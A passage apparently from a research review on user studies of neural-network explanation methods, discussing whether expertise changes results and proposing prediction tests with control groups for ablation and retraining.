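Most participants in these studies were novices, whereas the people who run ablation and retraining experiments are usually specialists. Expertise made little difference in the studies that tested for it. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1–6% better than the online participants. In the study by Xie and colleagues, postgraduates matched more contrastive maps correctly than first-years did, but the difference was within the margin of error.

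But these tasks mostly involved looking at pictures and needed only a few minutes of training, so they gave specialists little chance to use what they know. A specialist who doubts an explanation can also run another comparison, while the participants had to rely on what the researchers showed them. The effect sizes therefore probably don't transfer to specialists. The gap between how convincing an explanation is and how useful it is may well remain, since there is no evidence that expertise protects people from it.

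None of the participants received results from ablation or retraining. The earlier experiments on fooling images asked people to guess a network's labels, but did not first show them other fooling images with their labels. Those experiments measured what people could see in the images, so they do not show whether a set of counterexamples helps someone predict the network's next answer.

A similar test could work for the other methods. For ablation, researchers could see how removing some units changed a network's accuracy on each class, then predict which classes would lose accuracy if another unit were removed. For retraining, they could see how networks behaved after training on two versions of the data, then predict the effect of a third. Each test should include a control group that sees only the same networks' ordinary outputs, because people in Sixt and colleagues' study learned a lot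 from a grid of such examples.
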